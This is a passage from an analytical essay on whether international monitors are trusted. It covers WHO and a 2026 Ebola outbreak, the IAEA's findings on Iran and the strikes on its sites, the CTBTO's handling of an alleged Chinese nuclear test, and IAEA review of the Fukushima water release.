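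A government that had just left WHO and accused it of serving China thus treated the emergency as real within a day and rejected only the advice that came with the alert. It probably believed the alert readily because the affected governments had confirmed the outbreak themselves and Washington could ask them directly. WHO also had no evident reason to exaggerate. Following advice about borders requires a different kind of trust, because a government has to accept WHO's judgement about how to weigh its own citizens' safety against other countries' needs.

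The alarm proved justified. WHO's *Ebola disease caused by Bundibugyo virus* (2026) states that by 17 November Congo had reported 11,613 confirmed cases and 5,678 deaths, and that Kenya and Nigeria had also had cases. Gostin argues that travel bans slow the arrival of supplies and health workers and punish countries for being open. Congo and Uganda sequenced the virus quickly and shared the result, but they faced travel bans just as China had in 2020, when it delayed its data. Health ministers who find a suspicious cluster of deaths in future will probably know that openness did not spare Congo and Uganda from bans.

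## The International Atomic Energy Agency and Iran

Iran also argues that openness did not protect it, though it faced bombing rather than travel bans. It had hosted IAEA inspectors for decades when Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, and the Agency's governing body had voted against it the day before the bombing began. Iranian officials now call the Agency biased, while Western governments praise it as professional and impartial, but twenty years earlier most of the complaints came from Americans.

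### Who measures, who reports and who votes

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) of 1968, almost every country without nuclear weapons has promised never to acquire them. Each must sign a safeguards agreement, declare all its nuclear material and let the IAEA check the declaration. Inspectors weigh and sample the material, seal containers and install cameras. They send their results to the Director General, who reports to the Board of Governors, made up of 35 member states. Under Article XII.C of the IAEA's Statute, the Board decides whether a state has broken its agreement. If so, the Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports it to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.

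Many complaints about "the Agency" are about its Board, whose members are diplomats who vote as their governments instruct. An inspector can establish that a swab from a warehouse wall picked up processed uranium, and the Director General can report that the owner's explanation is not credible, but only the Board can declare this non-compliance.

### Complaints from Washington and Tehran

In 2002 an Iranian exile group revealed that Iran was secretly building a uranium enrichment plant at Natanz. Mohamed ElBaradei, then the agency's Director General, reported in November 2003 that Iran had hidden nuclear work for 18 years, but added that there was no evidence so far of a link to weapons. John Bolton, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, called the statement about weapons impossible to believe.

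The quarrel lasted throughout ElBaradei's time in office. In 2007 he agreed with Tehran on a timetable for Iran to answer old questions about its nuclear programme, and Condoleezza Rice, the American secretary of state, said that the IAEA was not in the business of diplomacy. Shaul Mofaz, an Israeli deputy prime minister, wanted him removed. In 2009 Israeli officials accused him of withholding evidence of weapons research, which he denied.

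Both sides were partly right. American intelligence agencies concluded in December 2007 that Iran had stopped its weapons programme in 2003, so ElBaradei had good reason to be cautious about claims of an active one. But the agencies also concluded that there had been a programme, as Bolton believed, and the IAEA largely agreed in 2015.

Yukiya Amano, a Japanese diplomat, became Director General in December 2009. A year later, newspapers published a leaked American cable from October 2009, in which US diplomats in Vienna reported Amano's assurance that he was "solidly in the U.S. court" on every key strategic decision, including the handling of Iran. Tehran took this as proof of bias. The diplomats also wrote that he would have to make concessions to developing countries, which wanted a fair-minded and independent Director General. The cable records what the diplomats thought Amano had told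 them shortly before he took office, when he had good reason to be agreeable to the Agency's largest contributor.

Amano's record in office is better evidence, and it is mixed. In 2011 he published the fullest account yet of Iran's suspected weapons research. In December 2015 he delivered the assessment that let the Board close that investigation. This cleared the way for carrying out the deal reached that July, in which Iran agreed to limit its enrichment and other governments agreed to lift sanctions. President Trump left the deal in May 2018, but Amano kept reporting that Iran was complying with it.

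Israel was dissatisfied with Amano too. The Mossad, its foreign intelligence service, seized Iran's nuclear archive in January 2018 and gave him documents, but The Jerusalem Post describes him as passive about them. Rafael Grossi, an Argentine diplomat, succeeded Amano in December 2019 and pressed Iran harder on what the archive contained. According to the newspaper, this is the main reason Tehran is angry with Grossi, although American and Israeli officials have at times found him too neutral.

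An official who favored each side in alternate years would attract complaints from both, so such complaints are not a reliable sign of fairness, though people often take them as one. The governments' opinions of each Director General seem to have depended largely on his latest report.

### Evidence from one side's spies

Much of the case against Iran began with documents from its enemies. In 2005 American officials showed the IAEA files describing work on a missile warhead, taken from a laptop that they said came from Iran. Iran called the files forgeries. For years the governments that supplied such material would not let the Agency give Iran copies of all of it, so Iran had to answer charges based on evidence it could not fully examine.

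Iran made the same argument again after Israel seized the archive. Iran International reports that in 2025 Iran accused the IAEA of relying on "fabricated documents" from Iran's adversaries to claim that the country had once run a pilot uranium plant at Varamin. Iran also dismissed the satellite images that the Agency cited.

Physical samples can settle some of this. In 2018 the Israeli prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, publicly named a warehouse at Turquzabad, near Tehran. Inspectors took samples there the following year and found particles of processed uranium. Particles can't be forged the way documents can, but they could have been planted, and Iran told the Agency that it had physical traces of tampering. However, inspectors found similar particles at Varamin, so a saboteur would have had to plant them at both sites.

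Even if every document is genuine, the choice of documents can be one-sided. Suppose two rival countries each hide four nuclear sites. An enemy's spies find three of the sites in one country and tell the inspectors, while nobody spies on the other country. The inspectors test every tip by the same standard and confirm all three, so they report three violations in one country and none in the other. The inspectors were impartial, but their record makes two equally guilty countries look very different.

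An anonymous analyst in Tehran, writing for the Stimson Center, an American research institute, makes a similar complaint, contrasting the pressure on Iran with the IAEA's silence about Israel's undeclared arsenal. Israel never joined the NPT, so the Agency has no right to search for those weapons. The inspectors are not to blame for that, but the treaty's limits are unlikely to reassure Iranian officials.

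### From the report of May 2025 to the Security Council

Grossi sent the Board a long report on Iran on 31 May 2025. The Board had asked for a full assessment the previous November and set a deadline, so he had little choice about the timing. The Board's resolution of 12 June, *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (IAEA, 2025), summarizes his main conclusions. Iran had failed to declare nuclear material and activities at Turquzabad, Varamin and Lavisan-Shian, which had been part of a structured secret programme until the early 2000s. It had kept material or contaminated equipment at Turquzabad until 2018, and inspectors did not know where it had gone. Iran was also the only state without nuclear weapons that was enriching uranium to a high level, which seriously concerned Grossi.

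The Board found that Iran's failures to cooperate since 2019 amounted to non-compliance, but put off reporting this to the Security Council. Iran replied that it would open a new enrichment site and upgrade its machines at Fordow, an underground plant, according to the German broadcaster DW.

Israel attacked the next morning, 13 June, the day inspectors were due to visit the new site at Isfahan. The United States joined the war on 22 June, and the fighting lasted 12 days in all. Seventeen months later, the IAEA still did not know exactly where the site was, according to the Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026).

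Early in July, President Masoud Pezeshkian enacted a law suspending cooperation with the IAEA. It banned inspections, new cameras and reporting until Iran had security guarantees for its sites. Hardliners called for Grossi's arrest and execution, and Iranian state television showed a cartoon with his face on the sight of a sniper's rifle aimed at Iran, according to Ynetnews' *Iran tells UN nuclear watchdog to end ‘double standards’ as cooperation stalls*. The Stimson Center's analyst writes that Iran expelled the inspectors, but the IAEA announced that it had withdrawn them over security concerns. The distinction has legal consequences, as it did when inspectors left Iraq in December 1998, and Iran now argues that the Agency suspended inspections first.

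That September, Iran and the IAEA agreed on a procedure for resuming inspections. But Britain, France and Germany had already begun to restore the UN sanctions lifted in January 2016 under the nuclear deal. The United Nations recorded only four votes for a Security Council resolution to keep them lifted, and Iran, Russia and China have refused to recognize the outcome. By November inspectors had visited many of the undamaged sites. The Board then passed another resolution demanding information and access, and Iran cancelled the September agreement (Davenport, 2025, *IAEA Passes Resolution on Iran*).

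On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran again, killing its supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, on the first day. The strikes also hit nuclear sites. According to Iran Daily's *US, Israel to blame for war crimes*, Iran counts 17 waves of attacks on its safeguarded sites over the two years, including one that struck a structure 350 metres from the Bushehr reactor. Fighting stopped and started through the summer, and the Board voted twice more.

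| Date | What the Board did | For | Against | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 2005 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 22 | 1 | 12 |
| February 2006 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 27 | 3 | 5 |
| June 2025 | Found Iran in non-compliance | 19 | 3 | 11 |
| November 2025 | Demanded information and access | 19 | 3 | 12 |
| June 2026 | Recalled the 2025 finding and put off the report | 21 | 3 | 10 |
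| September 2026 | Reported Iran to the Security Council | 23 | 3 | 8 |

In the June 2026 resolution, the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), the Board recalls the June 2025 finding of non-compliance rather than making a new one, regrets that Iran has not remedied the non-compliance, and leaves the report to the Security Council for later. The Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) instead treats the resolution as the finding of non-compliance and gives Iran's refusal to admit inspectors after the bombing as the reason.

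Iran's foreign ministry spokesman, Esmaeil Baghaei, argued in September that the supposed violations resulted from the attacks, according to IntelliNews' *IAEA board reports Iran to Security Council* (2026). That cannot be true of the finding that the Board adopted a day before the first attack. His argument is stronger against the June 2026 resolution, in which the Board also counted the lack of access to Iran's declared uranium among Iran's failures.

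On 9 September the Board asked Grossi to report Iran to the Security Council. The United States, Britain, France and Germany sponsored the request, and Russia, China and Niger voted against it. The UK Government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026) gives the sponsors' argument that the Statute obliged the Board to report non-compliance, and that the Board had already deferred this duty at five meetings to give Iran time. Because the Board could put off the duty for 15 months, politics could easily influence when it acted. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador to the IAEA, said that the vote had ruined confidence in the Agency's impartiality (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026).

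Baghaei pointed out that about a third of the Board had opposed the resolution or withheld support. But support had grown from 19 votes in November 2025 to 23 in September 2026, and since the Board had the same members both times, the increase came from governments that changed their votes. There had been a larger change since 2006, when Russia and China voted to report Iran to the Security Council, which went on to impose sanctions. In 2026 both opposed the report, and either could veto any new sanctions. The Agency had followed the same procedure in 2006 and 2026, but relations between the great powers had become much worse.

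### Were the reports inaccurate?

Iran makes four claims against the IAEA: that its reports are inaccurate, that it leaked secrets, that Iran's enemies used the agency's finding as a pretext for war, and that the agency kept silent about the attacks. Each needs a separate answer, because the secretariat could be guilty of one and not another.

In *Iran Statement at the IAEA BoG on Iran Safeguards Agreement*, Najafi (2026) told the Board that in 25 years of inspections the Agency had never reported the diversion of "even one gram" of material. He also said that the Board had closed the file on Iran's past activities in December 2015.

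Diversion means taking nuclear material out of peaceful use for weapons, and inspectors detect it by comparing what a state has declared with what they find. The June 2025 finding was about material that Iran had never declared, so the finding could be correct even if Najafi's statement was true. The Board also found that the Agency was "not able to verify" that no diversion had occurred. Najafi was right that this lack of evidence does not show Iran has diverted anything, but wrong to suggest that the Board needed proof of diversion, since a state can also break its agreement by hiding material or refusing to explain it.

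The 2015 decision does not help Iran much either. The Mossad seized the archive and inspectors took the Turquzabad samples after it. A safeguards agreement also requires a state to declare all its nuclear material, regardless of how old the case is.

Iran has a stronger complaint about what the Board's resolution left out. Grossi's May 2025 report also stated that the Agency had no credible indications of a continuing secret programme like the old one. The resolution quoted his conclusions about the old programme at length but did not mention this. Iran also complained that it had not heard some key allegations before the report came out. If so, that was unfair, although the two sides had been arguing about the same sites since 2019.

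On the evidence available, then, the secretariat's report was probably accurate, and the Board's summary of it was selective.

### Did the Agency leak secrets?

Three days before the first strikes, the Iranian news agency Fars quoted an intelligence source who claimed to have proof, from captured Israeli documents, that the IAEA had passed Iran's confidential letters to Israel, along with the names of nuclear scientists who were later assassinated. TASS repeated the claim in *IAEA cooperated with Israel against Iran*.

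Iranian media then published some of the documents. According to Iran International, they included a 2016 letter in which Israel's ambassador to the IAEA asked Grossi for a meeting, and emails between her and an Israeli academic about panel discussions. These documents do not show that anyone leaked anything. Grossi was Argentina's ambassador in Vienna in 2016, and ambassadors routinely ask each other for meetings.

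Grossi had made his own accusation the day before. Shafaq News' *IAEA director accuses Iran of breaching trust* reports that he said Iran had secretly obtained and studied confidential IAEA documents, and that the Agency had "conclusive evidence" of this. His accusation suggests that the Agency's confidential documents are not very hard to steal, and it does not clear the Agency of leaking to Israel.

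Iran has since made a better argument, which doesn't assume that staff in Vienna are disloyal. In November 2026 it told member states that information from inspections could reach the United States, a Board member, and help it to plan attacks. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran also cited an American offer of up to $20 million for information about its nuclear programme. Every Board member receives the Director General's reports, and the Associated Press quoted the confidential report of 13 November on the day it went out. The secretariat does not share the detailed designs of plants, but a country planning to bomb them may not need those designs.

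Before the first attacks, Iran had 440.9 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 per cent, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Nobody outside Iran knows how much survived. The IAEA believes more than 200 kilograms remain at one site, according to The Jerusalem Post's *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UNSC*. If inspectors returned and confirmed this, they would reassure the world that the uranium was accounted for but also reveal its location to two hostile air forces.

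Grossi has answered a different objection, that Iran is too dangerous for inspectors. The Jerusalem Post reports that in September he pointed out that inspectors had kept working in Ukraine, where the war was worse and more constant. This is a good reply to Najafi's claim that safe access is "materially impossible". But Ukraine wants the inspectors there, and Russia is not bombing the country to destroy its uranium, so the comparison does not address Iran's fear of being targeted.

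That fear also makes Iran's refusal harder to interpret. Suppose a government thinks it 30 per cent likely that Iran is hiding some of the uranium for a bomb. In peacetime, a state hiding uranium might refuse inspectors 95 per cent of the time, and an innocent one only 10 per cent. By Bayes' rule, a refusal would then raise the government's estimate to about 80 per cent. After two bombing campaigns, an innocent state might be frightened enough to refuse 80 per cent of the time, and the same refusal would raise the estimate only to 34 per cent.

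A guilty state can exploit this confusion. The IAEA has suggested that Iran consider "technical and gradual measures" to let inspectors back. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume*, reports that inspectors visited only Bushehr in the quarter before the Board's November meeting that year. That plant burns low-enriched Russian fuel, and nobody suspects it. Inspectors would normally check highly enriched uranium every month, so by mid-November 2026 they had missed about 17 checks.

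### Was the finding a pretext?

China, Iran and Russia claimed in September 2026 that the June 2025 finding was politically motivated and "paved the way for attacks" (Iran's Permanent Mission in Vienna, *China Iran and Russia Joint Statement at IAEA BoG*, 2026). The charge is easy to believe because Iran was bombed the morning after the vote.

Israel had been preparing for much longer than that. Netanyahu said afterwards that he had ordered the plan in November 2024 and had first meant to carry it out in April 2025. In its resolution, the Board called for more diplomacy and supported the talks then under way between Washington and Tehran. It did not authorize force. Israel would very likely have attacked even if the resolution had failed.

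The attackers did use the Agency's work. When Netanyahu announced the strikes, he said that Iran had enough highly enriched uranium for nine bombs, which matched what IAEA inspectors had measured in May. He added a claim from Israeli intelligence that Iran had recently taken steps to turn the uranium into weapons. The inspectors could not confirm that claim. On 17 June Grossi told CNN that the inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to build a nuclear weapon. Baghaei replied that Grossi had said so too late.

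That was a little unfair to Grossi, whose May report had contained much the same assessment. But few people read to the end of a long technical report, and he could have repeated the point loudly on 12 June, when the Board left it out. Washington probably would not have listened, since Trump dismissed the American intelligence agencies' March assessment that Iran was not building a bomb.

The United States went to war with Iraq in 2003 despite the IAEA's findings, while Israel drew on some of the agency's findings when it went to war with Iran. The secretariat did not recommend force in either case and had no means of preventing it. It can hardly conceal a violation to avoid prompting an attack, because governments would then stop believing its reports that a state is complying. But it can state prominently, in the same document as its findings, what they do not establish, and it can object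 publicly when a government or its own Board leaves out those limits.

Iran let inspectors count its enriched uranium, and Israel used the total to justify an attack. Other governments under inspection will have noticed, and they may decide that cooperation is dangerous.

### Should the Agency condemn attacks?

Pezeshkian gave the IAEA's failure to condemn the bombing as a reason for ending cooperation, and accused the Agency of double standards. Grossi had told the Board on 13 June 2025 that nobody should ever attack a nuclear facility, whatever the circumstances, and recalled resolutions in which the Agency's members had agreed on this. But he did not condemn Israel or, later, the United States. A year later, Baghaei accused him of "deliberate bias", according to Dawn's *Tehran accuses IAEA chief of ‘deliberate bias against Iran’* (2026).

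The Agency has been more outspoken in the past. In June 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi reactor under IAEA safeguards. Sigvard Eklund, then Director General, said that Israel had also attacked the safeguards system. The Board condemned Israel, as did the Security Council, with American support. This stance had consequences for the Agency in 1982, when its General Conference rejected Israel's credentials, the American delegation walked out, and Washington suspended its participation for several months.

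In March 2022, a week after Russia invaded Ukraine, the Board voted by 26 to 2 to deplore Russia's actions, including its seizure of nuclear sites. Grossi has avoided saying who shelled the Zaporizhzhia power plant, which Russian forces occupy. His language about attacks on nuclear plants has thus been similar in the two wars. The Board, however, named Russia but did not mention the bombing of Iran in its resolution of June 2026. Najafi complained that the text described the situation "as if nothing had happened" (Newsday). The charge of double standards is fair against the Board but weaker against Grossi. He had less excuse for vagueness over Iran, though, because Israel and the United States announced their attacks, while Russia and Ukraine each blamed the other for the shelling.

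Russia and China want the Agency to treat the attacks as the cause of the whole dispute. In *H.E. Ambassador Li Song's Statement under the agenda item 5(f) on Iran*, China's ambassador, Li (2026), said that the two campaigns had severely obstructed inspections and dealt a serious blow to the NPT. Russia and China said in their joint statement with Iran that further cooperation required guarantees against new attacks, and that reporting Iran to the Security Council had no legal basis. Earlier, in *Statement by the delegation of the Russian Federation*, the Russian delegation to the IAEA (2025) had argued that Grossi's report contained no request for a Board resolution. Even if so, the Board can adopt a resolution without a request from him.

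Both governments have interests at stake, as the Western ones do. Russia built the Bushehr reactor and supplies its fuel, and it opposed the 2022 resolution about its conduct in Ukraine. But their point about guarantees is reasonable, and the Western governments avoid it in their reply. In the UK Government's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in Iran* (2026), the four sponsors accept that "safety concerns" have affected inspections. They do not mention that the United States, one of the four, had caused many of those concerns.

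A Director General who condemned an attack would be judging a question about the law of war as well as nuclear safety. Israel and the United States said they were acting to prevent an Iranian bomb, and it is for the Security Council to decide whether that could justify the strikes. A Director General who made that judgment would probably lose the attackers' trust and might lose their funding. Grossi became a candidate for UN Secretary-General in 2025, which gave Iran another reason to suspect that he did not want to offend Washington.

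Silence about an attack on a safeguarded site also has drawbacks. Bombing such a site endangers inspectors, breaks the continuous record of where the uranium is, and may release radiation, all of which are the Agency's concern. If its head speaks plainly about an inspected state's failures but only in generalities about the attackers, the inspected state will notice the difference, even if he has lawful reasons for it.

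The best course is probably for the Director General to issue a statement in a fixed form after every attack on a safeguarded site. It would name any attacker that has admitted responsibility, describe the damage and any radiation, list the inspections that the attack has prevented, and repeat the members' rule against such attacks. It would leave questions of self-defence and punishment to the Security Council and the Board. Iran and the attackers could then compare the wording with what the Agency had published about Ukraine.

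Such a statement would not have satisfied Iran in 2025, and it would not bring the inspectors back now. In November 2026 Iran told the IAEA that it could not discuss monitoring while Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites again. Although the IAEA can send inspectors at short notice, it cannot guarantee that the sites they visit will not be bombed.

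## Letting rival states check the data: nuclear tests and Fukushima water

Governments have to take the IAEA's reports on Iran largely on trust because they cannot repeat the inspectors' measurements. Two other arrangements require less trust. The organization that monitors for nuclear tests gives its members the recordings along with its own analysis, so a sceptical government can redo the analysis. In Japan, Chinese scientists eventually collected seawater near the wrecked Fukushima nuclear plant and tested it in China.

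### How the test-ban system divides the work

The 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty bans every nuclear explosion, however small. It has not entered into force because it lacks nine of the 44 required ratifications, including those of China, the United States and Russia, which revoked its ratification in 2023. The treaty's organization, the CTBTO, has built most of its monitoring network anyway, under a provisional secretariat in Vienna. By February 2026, 307 of the 337 planned stations and laboratories were running.

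The network uses four methods. Seismic stations record vibrations in the ground, hydroacoustic stations detect sound in the oceans, and infrasound stations detect sound in the air too low for people to hear. Together these three show that something exploded or shook, and roughly where. Radionuclide stations filter the air for radioactive particles and gases. Only they can show directly that an explosion was nuclear, but an underground test may not leak any radioactive material for weeks, if at all.

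All the recordings go to a data centre in Vienna. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) describes how the centre processes the seismic recordings. Software compares the signal's strength over a short period with its average over a longer one, and records an arrival when the ratio passes a set level. It then searches for a single place and time that could explain the arrivals at several stations. Analysts correct the resulting list and publish a Reviewed Event Bulletin. About 60 per cent of the events in the bulletin come from the automatic list, and the analysts find the rest by other means.

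Member states can obtain the raw recordings as well as the bulletins. The centre uses standard criteria to screen out events that look natural, but it does not judge whether any of the others was a nuclear test. *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (Osugi, 2026) points out that, under the treaty's protocol, that judgement belongs to the member states. They presumably wanted to keep it because a verdict could lead to sanctions or bring foreign inspectors to a military site.

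North Korea's six nuclear tests, between 2006 and 2017, were easy cases because North Korea boasted about them, so no government had to decide whether to believe the staff in Vienna. The network detected all six. In February 2013, member states had a first automatic estimate in little more than an hour, before North Korea announced the test. The Security Council imposed or tightened sanctions after each test, and China voted in favor each time.

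After North Korea's 2017 nuclear test, NORSAR (2017), a Norwegian foundation that monitors earthquakes and explosions, said that seismic data alone could not show whether the device was a hydrogen bomb, as the country claimed. Leaked radioactive material might give a clue, but perhaps only after weeks, because traces of the 2013 test had taken 55 days to reach a station in Japan.

### The accusation against China

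*Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (DiNanno, 2026) contains an accusation that was much harder to check. Thomas DiNanno, the American under-secretary of state for arms control, told a disarmament conference in Geneva that China had conducted a nuclear test on 22 June 2020. He said China had hidden its testing by decoupling, which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity so that less of its energy shakes the surrounding rock. He did not say what time the test took place or provide any evidence.

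Robert Floyd, the Australian who heads the CTBTO's secretariat, responded the same day in *Statement by Robert Floyd, Executive Secretary of the CTBTO* (2026). He said that the network had not detected any event "consistent with the characteristics of a nuclear weapon test explosion", and that more detailed analysis had not changed this finding. He added that the network can detect explosions equal to about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, roughly 3 per cent of the Hiroshima bomb.

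On 17 February another American official, Christopher Yeaw, gave an exact time, 9:18 a.m. GMT, and a magnitude of 2.75. In a new statement that day, Floyd (2026) said that the network had detected two very small seismic events at that time, 12 seconds apart. Both were far below the 500-tonne level, so no one could confidently assess their cause from this data alone.

Osugi finds it unclear why the two statements differ and suggests that Washington and the secretariat may have been in contact. Another possible explanation is that Yeaw's statement gave the staff an exact time to check in the recordings. Until then, the public accusation had contained only a date. According to Kitov, the reviewed bulletin for that date lists only one event in the region, a stronger tremor more than an hour after the pair at 9:18.

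The two statements don't contradict each other, but many people who saw only the first must have taken it as a denial. *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China's Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur*, from the American institute CSIS, quotes the first statement to support the institute's view that no known tremor that day pointed to China's test site. A secretariat that leaves the verdict to governments can still influence their judgment by how it reports what it did not find.

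### What the recordings showed

The signal looks somewhat like that of an explosion. NORSAR found that its compressional waves, which squeeze and stretch the rock, were strong compared with its shear waves, which move the rock from side to side. *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (Liang, 2026) reports that NORSAR also said natural earthquakes can produce the same pattern, especially when only one good station has recorded them. In this case, the one good station was at Makanchi in Kazakhstan, several hundred kilometres away. NORSAR would neither confirm nor refute the accusation.

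The 12-second gap also has two possible explanations. The cavity left by an underground explosion can collapse and cause another tremor, and Rombach (2026), in *China's Secret Nuclear Tests*, argues that the recording matches this. But Science's *Allegations of a Chinese nuclear blast may reignite weapons testing* (2026) notes that ordinary earthquakes can also come in close pairs. Floyd's coordinates put the two events about 59 kilometres apart, whereas an explosion and the collapse of its cavity would happen in the same place. Osugi adds that both points are more than 100 kilometres from the test site. However, a location worked out from such weak signals could easily be wrong by tens of kilometres, so these distances do not rule out a Chinese test.

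Rombach's strongest argument is that a decoupled explosion, one set off in a cavity to muffle it, would have been too large for the chemical experiments that the treaty allows. The State Department estimated the apparent yield at 10 tonnes of TNT. Decoupling in rock can reduce the apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40, so the true yield would have been 200 to 400 tonnes. The argument is partly circular, because he gets the larger figure by assuming that China hid an explosion in a cavity. Without that assumption, the tremor could have come from a few tonnes of ordinary explosive, as the nuclear analyst Christopher Wright told Science.

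Small tremors are also common in the region. Kitov reprocessed the network's recordings for 21 to 23 June 2020 with a more sensitive method, which searches for signals that resemble those of known earlier events. He found 30 events in an area about the size of France, where the bulletin listed only one. An analyst would still have to confirm them. Kitov thinks most came from mines and other industry, judging by the time of day they occurred.

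Weak evidence of this kind can leave honest governments with very different conclusions. Suppose the recorded pattern is three times as likely after an explosion as after an earthquake. An official in Washington who already thought an explosion 50 per cent likely should now think it 75 per cent likely, while an official elsewhere who started at 5 per cent should now think it only about 14 per cent likely. Both have used the recording correctly, and both would still have to judge whether any explosion was nuclear. If the signal were strong, their starting beliefs would hardly matter. *The 27 February 2022 Lop Nor Earthquake* (Gibbons, Chaves and Fisk, 2022) found that recordings of a magnitude 4.8 event near the test site looked more like those of earlier earthquakes than those of past nuclear tests.

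### A dispute that left the secretariat alone

China called the accusation groundless and said Washington wanted an excuse to resume its own tests. In October 2025, President Trump had ordered testing "on an equal basis" with other countries. *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on February 25, 2026* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, records a reporter quoting Floyd's second statement and asking for a comment. The spokeswoman criticized the United States but not the CTBTO. Washington had based its public case on a recording from a CTBTO station.

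Floyd avoided the treatment that ElBaradei and Grossi received. The treaty's division of labour probably helped, because his secretariat had issued no verdict for either side to attack. He was also lucky that the signal was unclear. If it had been clear enough to embarrass one of the two governments, that government might have criticised the people who recorded it.

China and the United States may each hold further evidence. The geophysicist Paul Richards told Science that seismologists in China surely have better recordings, from a national network that is largely closed to outsiders. Yeaw would not say whether the United States had intelligence beyond the seismic readings, according to OPB's *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (2026). Shared stations gave other countries data to examine, but they did not make the two rivals share their own.

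Governments could ask for clarification or request an on-site inspection only once the treaty is in force, but the CTBTO is already practising for inspections. In *Меня тревожит, когда государства допускают возвращение к ядерным испытаниям*, a November 2026 interview in Kommersant, Floyd describes an exercise then under way in Namibia with about 250 experts from more than 60 countries, including Russia. One team plays the inspectors, and others play the inspected state and the states that requested the inspection.

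The United States has meanwhile worked on its own sensors. On 30 September 2026 it set off an underground chemical explosion to improve its detection of small nuclear tests, according to The Straits Times' *US says it conducted experiment aimed at improving ability to detect nuclear* (2026). Nine days later, in the Arms Control Association's *The CTBT at 30* (2026), the association's director said that no one had yet independently confirmed the accusation. He proposed that the nuclear powers agree on voluntary checks at their test sites. The Biden administration had already invited observers from the other four main nuclear powers to its test site in Nevada, but China and Russia declined, according to Rombach.

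### The water at Fukushima

After an earthquake and tsunami wrecked the Fukushima Daiichi plant in 2011, its operator, TEPCO, had to keep cooling the melted fuel with water, which became radioactive. A treatment system called ALPS removes most of the radioactive substances, but it cannot remove tritium, a form of hydrogen that is part of the water itself. By 2021 the treated water filled about a thousand tanks. In April that year Japan decided to dilute it and release it into the Pacific over several decades.

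Japan asked the IAEA to review the plan, and the two signed terms of reference in July 2021. The Agency's task force included IAEA staff and outside experts from 11 countries. TEPCO's *Safety review by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)* lists China, South Korea and Russia among them. The task force made five missions to Japan and published six technical reports, according to World Nuclear News' *Fukushima water release is safe, IAEA concludes*. In July 2023 the IAEA concluded that the plan met international safety standards and that the release would have "a negligible radiological impact on people and the environment". It added that it would have to revisit many of the technical questions once the release began.

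China had four main complaints about the review:

- Japan had chosen the sea before it asked for a review, so the Agency never compared the plan with alternatives such as longer storage.
- The Agency relied on Japanese data and on a few samples that TEPCO had collected.
- The report did not fully reflect the views of the outside experts. Liu Senlin, the Chinese member of the task force, called it hasty and said that the Agency had used the experts' comments only for reference.
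- Nobody could promise that the treatment system would work reliably for 30 years.

The complaint about alternatives was accurate. The IAEA's report acknowledged this limit, and Grossi wrote in its foreword that the report neither recommended nor endorsed Japan's policy. The complaint about samples was also partly justified. The IAEA had arranged for laboratories in several countries to test the same treated water, and they largely confirmed TEPCO's measurements, but TEPCO had drawn the water and no Chinese laboratory took part.

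China did not hold itself to the same standards, however. Japan planned to release at most 22 trillion becquerels of tritium a year, and China's Qinshan nuclear plant had released several times as much in 2020. China replied that water from a normal reactor has never touched melted fuel. That distinction is reasonable for the other radioactive substances, but tritium is the same wherever it comes from.

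### Sampling by other countries' laboratories

Japan began releasing the Fukushima water on 24 August 2023. China, until then the largest foreign market for Japanese seafood, stopped importing it the same day. The IAEA kept staff at the plant and published live readings, but the readings came from TEPCO. In its first full report after the release began, the IAEA repeated that the discharge met the standards, but China did not change its position. In October 2023 a Chinese laboratory joined an IAEA comparison of seawater, sediment and fish, but Beijing said this was not the independent monitoring it wanted.

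On 20 September 2024, Japan and China announced a way to resolve their dispute over the Fukushima water. Scientists from other countries would take part in sampling coordinated by the IAEA, and each laboratory would make its own measurements. That October, scientists from China, South Korea and Switzerland collected seawater from a boat near the plant. They took their samples home, measured tritium, caesium and other substances, and could compare their results with those of the IAEA and Japan. Later sampling rounds included treated water inside the plant.

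A Chinese official would find it harder to doubt a measurement from a Chinese laboratory that had handled the sample throughout than one from TEPCO or the IAEA.

| Date | Monitoring | China's imports of Japanese seafood |
|---|---|---|
| August 2023 | The release begins; IAEA staff are at the plant | Stopped |
| September 2024 | Japan accepts sampling by other countries' laboratories | China promises to resume them gradually |
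| January 2025 | China finds nothing abnormal in its October samples | Still stopped |
| June 2025 | China again reports normal results | Allowed from 37 of Japan's 47 prefectures |
| November 2025 | China announces no abnormal result | Stopped again |

The sampling probably helped to reopen the trade. China's customs authority cited both the international monitoring and China's own samples when it eased the ban in June 2025, whereas IAEA reports had given much the same reassurance for almost two years without leading China to ease it. But relations between the Chinese and Japanese governments had also improved, and sampling gave Beijing a way to lift the ban without admitting that it had been wrong. Either reassurance from the samples or these political reasons would be enough to explain the timing.

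The events of November 2025 are easier to interpret. Early that month, the first scallops shipped under the new rules reached China. Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, then told parliament that a Chinese attack on Taiwan could justify a Japanese military response. Within two weeks, according to Japanese press reports, Beijing had told Tokyo that it was halting the imports again because it needed more monitoring of the water. A Chinese spokeswoman said that Japan had not supplied promised technical documents, but also that there would be no market for Japanese seafood after Takaichi's remarks. The American Nuclear Society's *IAEA report confirms safety of discharged Fukushima water* records that the IAEA had again reaffirmed its conclusions that September.

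South Korea shows the same gap between measurement and policy, though it has no quarrel over Taiwan. Its government accepted the IAEA's findings in 2023 and its laboratory helped check the water, but it kept its 2013 ban on seafood from Fukushima and seven nearby prefectures. Voters disliked the idea of eating the fish, and laboratory results could do little to change that.

### What checking costs

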